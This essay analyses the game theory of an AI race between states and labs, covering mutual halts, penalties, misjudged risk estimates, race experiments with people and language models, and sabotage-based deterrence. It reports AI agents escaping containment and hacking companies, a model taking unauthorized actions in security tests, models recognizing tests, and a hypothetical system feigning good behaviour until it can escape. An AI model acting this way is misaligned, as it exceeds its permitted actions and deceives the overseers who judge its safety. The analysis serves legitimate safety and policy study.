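Tan finds that the severity of ruin does not affect the decision to race, while the risk threshold falls as loss of control gets worse, which makes a mutual halt easier to sustain. Both results are right because each compares building with a different alternative.

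| Decision | If the player doesn't build | Effect of a higher cost of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to break a mutual halt | Nobody builds | Discourages building |
| Whether to join a rival's race | The rival builds alone | None, if the risk is the same either way |

Tan switches between these comparisons when he explains why MAD fails for AGI. For a nuclear first strike, he derives a threshold of (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance of disarming the enemy. A higher cost of nuclear war raises this threshold and so deters a strike. But this formula is the same as the survival threshold for AGI. The cost of ruin stays in the nuclear version because Tan assumes that a country that doesn't strike keeps the peace and gets a payoff of 0, whereas in the AGI version a country that waits faces its rival's AGI.

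If both states could count on each other to wait, each would get at least 0 in the AGI version too. With AGI worth 2, leading would give a state −1.2, so neither would want to go first. The suicide region therefore has features of a stag hunt. Conversely, if a country is certain to be attacked and can't weaken the attack by striking first, it gets −5 whatever it does, so the cost of nuclear war doesn't affect its choice.

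Tan treats the cases differently because a country with a second strike can wait and expect its rival to keep the peace for fear of retaliation, while waiting gives a rival no such reason to hold back from AGI. Yet the rival also expects to lose by deploying anywhere in the suicide region, and if it knows this, it will deploy only out of fear of being second. Tan allows for this when he writes that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from deploying would "step off the ledge" and prioritize safety.

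The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for policymakers in which mutually assured destruction "is merely a baseline condition" rather than a deterrent. This applies only once a state has concluded that its rival won't stop building superintelligence. Until then, the prospect of destruction can still deter both states from starting.

Whether a rival would stop may also depend on what it sees. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. Only the more advanced firm's technology creates danger, and a firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

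If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. Restraint works here because it changes the rival's behaviour, which the cancellation takes as fixed. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. The model also relies on danger building gradually, so that a firm can show restraint before it is too late.

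Abraham and colleagues avoid the cancellation differently. In their model, exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses beforehand between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Going fast creates the additional danger, so a country that goes slowly and still finishes first makes everyone safer. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first.

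### Making the builder pay, or sharing the prize

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs alone. He proposes two ways to change them.

One option is an additional penalty that only the leader pays if its AGI proves unsafe. The penalty doesn't cancel because it isn't part of the follower's payoff. Tan calculates that it should be 2D. Each of the two states loses D if deployment goes wrong, so a planner who cared about both would count the loss twice, and the penalty makes the leader act as that planner would.

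Nobody can collect a fine after human extinction, and no state could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. Tan acknowledges both problems and suggests that developers deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. He considers the 2D figure most useful for disasters that people would survive.

His formula doesn't quite fit that arrangement, because it applies the penalty only when the AGI is unsafe. A smaller deposit would be enough if the developer were certain to lose it. With an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 9 from ruin, the deposit would be 3.6 instead of 18. That is more practical for a company, but it is hard to see who would hold the deposits of the United States and China, or withhold them from a state that had just won a decisive strategic advantage.

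The alternative is to share the value of a safe AGI. If the follower receives a share S, states race only above I/((1 − 2S)π), which rises without limit as S approaches one half. In the example where ruin is a loss of 9, a share of 39% would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together. If ruin were a loss of 90, the share would have to be 49%.

In the running example, sharing brings L closer to W, which shrinks (1 − p)(W − L)/2, the part of the incentive to join a race that doesn't cancel. But the loser has to believe that the winner will pay. A company can sign a contract that a court will enforce, whereas a government with a decisive strategic advantage could keep the money. Sharing seems most credible when the winner's advantage is modest, but then the race is less tempting anyway.

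### Four strategic worlds

The model by Roussel and colleagues leads to a more hopeful conclusion about a state whose rival races. As before, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a pausing state is slower but safe. C is the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

Each state has two thresholds for C, one for pausing when its rival pauses and one for pausing when its rival races. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, s the chance that a racing winner keeps control, and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the winner takes everything (W = 1 in their notation), pausing is the better choice when:

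Rival pauses: C ≥ r(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

Rival races: C ≥ rs(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

Here B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much speed a state gains by racing. For equal rivals with s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, r is one half and B is 1.5. A mutual pause is then stable if C is at least about 1.6, but pausing against a state that races is best only if C is at least about 8.9.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Stable outcome |
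|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. For equal rivals, Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma, Trust is a stag hunt, and Safe Harmony is a harmony game. In Safe Harmony, a state should pause even if its rival races. In the LessWrong model, that can be true only if loss of control is certain.

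A state that pauses can still finish first, so the harm from losing control still matters when it chooses between pausing and racing. Against an equal rival that races, a pausing state has an 18% chance of finishing first, and in that case nobody loses control. Pausing therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. This small reduction matters a lot if catastrophe is bad enough.

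"Pausing" in this model is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt. A state that stopped completely would have no chance of winning. Against a racing rival, the chance of catastrophe would be 15% whether the state stopped or raced, so racing would be better by 0.425 however large C was. The threshold of 8.9 is a reason for a state to build more carefully than its rival, but not to stop building while the rival continues.

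In the fourth world, Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This happens only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning if both choose the same policy, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Neither state then gains by changing its policy alone. If the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, it still has a 67% chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 0.57, compared with 0.47 if it races too. With the frontrunner paused, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33% and its expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.18.

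The frontrunner's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5%, from 15% if both raced. But the chance would be zero if the laggard paused as well, and the frontrunner has given up a good part of its lead to a less careful rival. With the other assumptions unchanged, whenever the frontrunner's chance of winning is above about 79%, there are some levels of harm from losing control at which it pauses and the laggard races. If the two are closer, any harm great enough to make the frontrunner pause against a racing laggard would make the laggard pause too.

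A leader can also pause while its rival catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In the paper's "pacing profile", a firm that is behind always races. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

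In the September model, racing is an equilibrium at low levels of danger, but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels racing no longer is. A firm that is strictly ahead sets the level of danger by itself, so its pause makes everyone safer until the rival catches up. In the LessWrong model, halting doesn't reduce the danger if the rival builds superintelligence. The September model is more realistic about years of gradual development, when a leader can slow down before anything irreversible happens. The LessWrong model may be more realistic about the last step, if superintelligence can escape as soon as somebody builds it.

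### When a second builder adds danger of its own

The cancellation also fails if joining the race makes disaster more likely. If two independent projects each carry a 20% risk, each player gets −3.24 when both build, but a player who halts alone gets −2.60. Mutual building is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

The second project adds this much danger only if it goes ahead after the first has succeeded. Let a be the chance that the winner, having kept control of its own superintelligence, fails to stop the loser's. Building in response to a rival who builds is then better than halting by

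(1 − p)(1 − 9ap)

This is negative when the added risk, ap, is above one-ninth, or about 11%. If each project has a 20% risk, the race equilibrium disappears only if the winner fails to stop its rival more than 56% of the time. At a 50% risk, the threshold is 22%. The added risk is smaller if both teams use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together.

Fear of losing can make racing an equilibrium again. If losing to a safe winner is worth −5 instead of −1, the added risk has to be above 43% before halting alone is better than racing. At a 20% risk, two fully independent projects would be worth −4.52 to each player, which is still better than the −5.80 from halting alone. A state that is terrified of its rival could therefore start a second project even though it knows this will make extinction more likely.

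*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, and likens several powers doing this to "global Russian roulette." If five powers each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41%. If the first controlled superintelligence stopped the other powers from building their own, the chance would stay at 10%, and the powers would be competing over which of them took that risk.

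Added danger doesn't necessarily stop a race, even if every project is free to finish. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each lab adds its own danger, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. But going faster improves a lab's chance of winning, and the lab bears only part of the harm its speed does to the industry.

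In Gan's main example, three competing labs take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their pace to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. That chance would be 53% with two labs racing and 81% with four. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, and adjusted the strength of the competition until three labs would race that fast.

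If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. If all three labs raise safety research from 5% of their computing power to 25%, they respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan expects the labs to race as fast as before, because each would still gain as much by getting ahead.

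## What happens when a player misjudges the payoffs

A government deciding whether to break a mutual halt has only its own estimates of the dangers and benefits of superintelligence. If those estimates are wrong, it may build superintelligence against its own interests.

Suppose the true payoffs are +1 for winning and −9 for loss of control, and the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of escaping control. Breaking the halt then has an expected payoff of −1, but any one of three mistakes would make it look worthwhile.

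| The player's mistake | What breaking the halt seems to be worth |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| Puts the chance of losing control at 5% | +0.50 |
| Thinks losing control is only 3 times as bad as winning is good | +0.20 |
| Thinks winning is 3 times as good as it really is | +0.60 |

Overestimating the risk can leave both players better off, but only if they both do it. If the true risk is 5% and both players know it, they race and get −0.45 each. If both believe it is 20%, they can keep the halt and get 0 each. If only one of them overestimates the risk, the other breaks the halt, and the player who overestimated it gets −1.40.

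### Dangers that nobody has seen

The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, and later tests showed that hydrogen bombs were far more powerful. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, let alone one that escaped control.

The nearest nuclear equivalent is the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded this was extremely unlikely. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the heated air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always larger, so the reaction would die out. They still wanted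 further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

If the Manhattan Project physicists had found a 20% chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, a country that wanted to survive would have had a good reason not to test it, even during a war. Whether to build superintelligence is the same kind of decision, but the physicists could calculate the risk from known laws and allow for errors by making pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses.

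Even so, calculations like this can leave something out. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers predicted. They hadn't realized how much one form of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion. AI researchers are much worse off than those designers, because they have no equations that give the chance of losing control and don't know which assumptions would be pessimistic enough.

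### What the estimates are estimates of

Without a calculation, people have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously and address different questions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two very different figures from Geoffrey Hinton. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports a figure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave to a New York Times columnist.

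| Who | When | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No later than August 2025 | AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years | 10% |
| Hinton | April 2024 | "The existential threat", with no deadline | More than 50% |
| Yudkowsky | No later than December 2025 | The columnist dying at the hands of AI | 99.5% |
| Yampolskiy | September 2026 | Human extinction | More than 99% |

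The heads of the AI companies give lower figures or none. Amodei and Musk have publicly put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis has said it is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

A player needs to know the chance of losing control if somebody builds superintelligence, and none of these estimates is quite that. Hinton's 10% also depends on whether anybody builds it in the next 20 years. If he thought there was an even chance of that, and that only superintelligence could wipe out humanity, his 10% would imply a 20% risk from building it. If winning is worth +1 and losing control −9, a player who used 10% would be indifferent about breaking a halt, while one who used 20% would clearly want to keep it. Loss of control also includes outcomes that people survive, so estimates of extinction may be too low for this reason as well.

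Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction."

People can also agree about how AI behaves today and disagree about the risk. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) was about 90% confident that current AI tries to do roughly what its developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. RohanS thought that if this is true, there was about an 80% chance that early superintelligences would do the same. But RohanS put the existential risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) above 10%, because of what AI might do in the rare exceptions.

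### Whether anyone could keep control

The best-known argument that control will fail is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. As Kraus summarizes it, engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't read its goals from those numbers. Training a system to succeed tends to produce one that acts as if it wants things, but not necessarily what its trainers wanted. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream.

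Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to three hard kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker, which in this case might be the superintelligence.

Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. Companies could use cheap AI models to monitor more capable ones, and tighter security at laboratories would make it harder for an AI to copy itself or start a pandemic. A superintelligence might also face billions of other capable AI systems, some on the side of humans. Most importantly, AI could help research how to control its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be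 too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell which of its proposals were right. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is both clever enough to be useful and safe enough to use.

The possibility of keeping control of a superintelligence is hard to rule out, so Kraus has a good reply to anyone who is 99.5% sure of disaster. But a player who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good needs to be more than 90% sure of keeping control before breaking a halt. Showing that control might be possible doesn't justify nearly that much confidence.

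The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about whether there will be a sudden jump from AI weak enough to study safely to AI strong enough to kill everyone. If capabilities grow smoothly, engineers can test their methods on each generation before building the next, and the players can correct their estimates of the payoffs. If there is a sudden jump, methods that worked on every earlier generation may fail on the first AI strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus doubts there will be a sudden jump, but nobody has ruled one out.

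### What tests of present AI can settle

Companies have evidence about the AI they have already built. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July.

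METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained them well or could stop them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

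This gives a player almost no information about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The models were safe mainly because they were too weak to be catastrophic, and a superintelligence by definition wouldn't be that weak. Even that reassurance may not last long. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

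Evidence that a model behaves well doesn't transfer easily to later models or to use outside tests, either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

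In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that calling the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" is "to put it generously". There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI would try to seize control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to do well on them.

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, the philosopher Skorburg (2026) is less worried. AI agents are still much less reliable than their capabilities suggest, so Skorburg thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely for now, but expects companies to close this gap. A builder could therefore look at the same evidence as METR and honestly reach a much lower estimate of the danger.

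### The most optimistic builder decides

If any one of several players can build superintelligence, the lowest estimate of the danger matters much more than the average. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem for people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful, the chance that someone overestimates its value badly enough to start it rises with the number of people who could.

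In one model, people who are neither selfish nor biased towards optimism each estimate the value of a project. Its true value is −1, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good idea. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

For superintelligence, suppose the true risk is above the threshold at which a halt becomes stable, and each actor has an independent chance m of wrongly placing it below. The chance that at least one of N actors makes this mistake is

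1 − (1 − m)^N

If each actor has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the payoffs, the chance that at least one does is 41% for five actors and 65% for ten. A halt that any of ten actors could break would therefore be more likely than not to fail, even if all of them should want to keep it.

But the errors wouldn't be independent, because AI companies hire from the same universities, read the same research and use similar tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a misleading safety result appears. If it does, each actor has a 30% chance of underestimating the risk. Otherwise, each has a 5% chance. Each actor's overall chance is still 10%.

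| How the actors' errors are related | At least one of five is wrong | At least one of ten is wrong | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 65% | 0.001% |
| Partly shared | 35% | 52% | 0.05% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If players tend to misjudge the payoffs in the same way, it is less likely that any of them will break the halt by mistake. But if one does, the others are more likely to make the same mistake, in which case none of them would object.

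The 10% may be too low for the actors who matter. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the ability to start a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. The companies closest to building superintelligence are run by people who decided it was worth trying, so they are not a random sample of informed opinion. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that with a general bias towards optimism, even a single actor may be likely to go ahead with something very harmful.

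The case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, shows how hard these judgements can be. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he told his colleagues and, as Bostrom and colleagues describe it, set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

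One remedy is for each actor to ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If nine well-informed rivals have considered the same question and judged the risk too high, a tenth who disagrees has probably made a mistake. In one version of the model, an actor who shares the decision with three others should go ahead only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing. A purely selfish builder should reason similarly, since it would also die if it were wrong. But its rivals' restraint is evidence only if they are holding back because of the danger, and they may just lack the chips.

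Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information, deferring to existing laws or holding a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. The biologists had to wait less than a year, though, and weren't giving up a chance to dominate their rivals.

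The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may be so, but reply that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that people in the past may have been far too deferential for other reasons. A simpler reply in the case of superintelligence is that the world may not recover from losing control of it, as it usually can from a dissident's mistake.

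Self-interest makes the problem worse. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Tan presents the saviour premium, the extra reason a builder has to race when it thinks its rival is more careless, as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. The curse needs only random errors, whereas the premium needs each builder to trust itself more than its rival, but the two can easily occur together. Two builders can't both be the more careful one, so if both think they are, at least one is racing because of a mistake.

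### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can test whether people respond sensibly to a risk when they know exactly how large it is. In the race experiment that Fernández Domingos and Han published in July 2026, the instructions gave the maximum chance of a setback, and participants' screens showed the risk they had built up so far. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished.

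In each round, the two players got 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who had advanced further at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and the two split it if they were level. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

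The resulting game depends on the risk. The table gives a player's average earnings over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, if neither player changes their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56% |

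At 10% the game is a deadlock, since both players do slightly better if both are always unsafe than if both are always safe. At 60% and 90% it is a stag hunt. Two people who were always safe at 90% would earn almost nine times as much as two who were always unsafe, yet participants chose unsafe more than half the time, though somewhat less often than at 10%.

The table simplifies the game, because real players can change their minds between rounds. A player who expects an unsafe opponent also has little to gain by being safe. Still, as the risk changed, the participants' choices changed far less than their earnings would have.

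Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models in August. They compared 420 records of play from seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, humans chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models from Google. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its pattern of play was different.

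It isn't clear that the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect. In races with three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was leading, it chose the unsafe option 6% of the time if the prompt described its company's executive as cautious, but 63% of the time if the prompt described the executive as a risk-taker. If a government asked a language model whether to race, the answer might therefore depend more on how the question was worded than on the risk.

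In both experiments, a player's risky choices endangered only that player, so anyone who chose safe throughout could never suffer a setback. Refusing to build superintelligence gives no such protection, so restraint should be harder against a rival who races. On the other hand, people might be more careful if a mistake would kill their families rather than just cost them £2. Neither experiment tests which effect is stronger.

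### Whether a smaller disaster would correct the mistake

A limited disaster might give the players the evidence they lack. Kraus thinks society is unlikely to build superintelligence without noticing the danger, because visible harms along the way could alarm the public and push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares are doubtful because "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks." After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests, but they kept enlarging their arsenals.

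The summer of 2026 offered a small test of this. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the book's first anniversary, report that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations.

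Cotra wrote in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety, and that the incidents, along with faster AI progress, had persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that development should slow down soon. On 30 September METR's president testified at a Senate hearing entitled "Rogue AI" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). These were quick reactions to incidents that killed nobody, which counts against the view that warnings achieve nothing. But the White House accord that followed set no limit on speed.

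People can also draw different lessons from incidents like these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. An optimist can conclude that somebody should have checked the connection, and a pessimist that AI will do real damage whenever people make an ordinary mistake. Warnings can also go unnoticed. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it only in August.

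How much a warning changes a player's mind depends on what the player already believed. Suppose control is either fairly easy, with a 2% risk, or hard, with a 50% risk, and a certain kind of accident is three times as likely if control is hard.

| Belief that control is hard, before the accident | Risk before | Belief afterwards | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 25% | 14% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 3% | 3.4% |

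With a threshold of 10%, the accident would persuade the first player, but not the second, to keep a halt. So a warning that changes most people's minds may still not persuade the most optimistic builder, who can break the halt alone. Tan's warning shot, which only makes ruin look worse, would do even less to slow a race.

A disaster can also make winning look more valuable. The destruction of Hiroshima showed how terrible nuclear weapons were, and Stalin responded by speeding up the Soviet bomb project. If an AI accident raised a government's estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% but also convinced it that winning was worth three times as much, the highest risk it would accept would rise from 10% to 25%, and it would still want to build.

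A player who misjudges the payoffs may not get a smaller disaster to learn from. If AI improves gradually, systems too weak to take over will probably cause some visible harm first. If it improves suddenly, the first serious failure could be the last. A system planning to escape would also have a reason to behave well until it was confident of succeeding, and its makers might take years of good behavior as evidence that they had made it safe.

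## Whether threats of sabotage can replace nuclear retaliation

The danger of losing control of a superintelligence won't deter a government that feels sure it can keep control. Its rivals can't usefully retaliate once the superintelligence is built, but they might be able to stop the project before then.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a deterrent based on this possibility, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect any state that tries to dominate the world through AI to face sabotage from its rivals. China would threaten American projects, the United States would threaten Chinese ones, and Russia, which is further behind, might threaten both. Each would fear that a rival could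 lose control of its AI, which might kill everyone, or keep control and use the AI to dominate other states.

The threats get more severe in steps. Spies first find out what the rival is doing. Hackers or insiders can then secretly sabotage an AI model's training, so that it performs badly and its makers may not know why. If that fails, a state can openly use cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is a missile strike on the data centre, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort. After that, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

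Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default situation for states, whether or not they sign anything. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) defended this claim against critics. The largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies also need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on them.

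All this is good evidence that states could sabotage each other's projects, but it doesn't show that anyone is already deterred. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND, Mazarr sees little sign that either superpower is thinking this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition. American AI companies also say publicly that they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected foreign governments to attack them for it.

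### When building alone stops paying

In the example with payoffs of +1, −1 and −9, a player who breaks a mutual halt expects to gain 0.50 if the chance of losing control is 5%. Suppose that a rival has a probability s of stopping the project, and that a builder whose project fails in this way loses k. If the sabotage doesn't work, the builder faces the same gamble as before. Building alone is now worth

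(1 − s) × 0.50 − sk

and it stops paying when

s > 0.50 / (0.50 + k)

For a risk of p, the 0.50 becomes 1 − 10p. The table shows the probability of success that sabotage needs to deter a builder who believes the risk is 5%, and one who believes it is zero.

| Builder's loss if sabotage succeeds (k) | Builder believes the risk is 5% | Builder believes the risk is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never deters | Never deters |
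| 0.1 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 11% | 20% |

If a builder would lose as much by failing as it would gain by winning, a one-in-three chance of sabotage is enough to deter it when the risk of losing control is 5%. A one-in-two chance can deter even a builder who is certain of keeping control. Yampolskiy's argument would not deter such a builder, because it relies on the builder's own fear of superintelligence. MAIM could therefore make a halt stable when the risk is below the 10% threshold, or when a player wrongly believes that it is.

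The first row of the table is a serious problem for MAIM, because if a builder loses nothing by failing, it may as well try. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so the threat may not deter anyone. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis similarly doubted that sabotage would hurt a determined rival enough.

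The two losses aren't quite equal, because a state that builds and fails has also wasted its money. But it wastes much less if hackers spoil one training run and leave the data centre intact, and it can then try again. If sabotage independently had an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts wasn't stopped.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a state that builds superintelligence anyway. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable argument for using sabotage to slow a rival down, but it makes MAIM less like nuclear deterrence. The state making the threats would have to keep attacking, whereas a nuclear threat works only if nobody has to carry it out.

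### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

For sabotage to succeed, a rival must see the project as a threat, decide to attack it and then do enough damage. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If the other two conditions were also 70% likely, the chance that sabotage succeeds, s, would be 34%. A builder who saw a 5% risk of losing control would then be deterred only if failure would be about as bad for it as winning would be good.

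In one respect, the threat of sabotage is more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a state that stops a rival's project may save itself. Kahn's president gains nothing by firing missiles after the enemy's have landed. In the running example, a player who halts while its rival builds gets a payoff of −1.40 at a 5% risk. If successful sabotage would bring that back to 0, an attack with an even chance of success would raise the player's payoff by 0.70 on average. If the attack could also start a nuclear war that would lower the attacker's payoff by a further 9, it would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of war was below about 8%.

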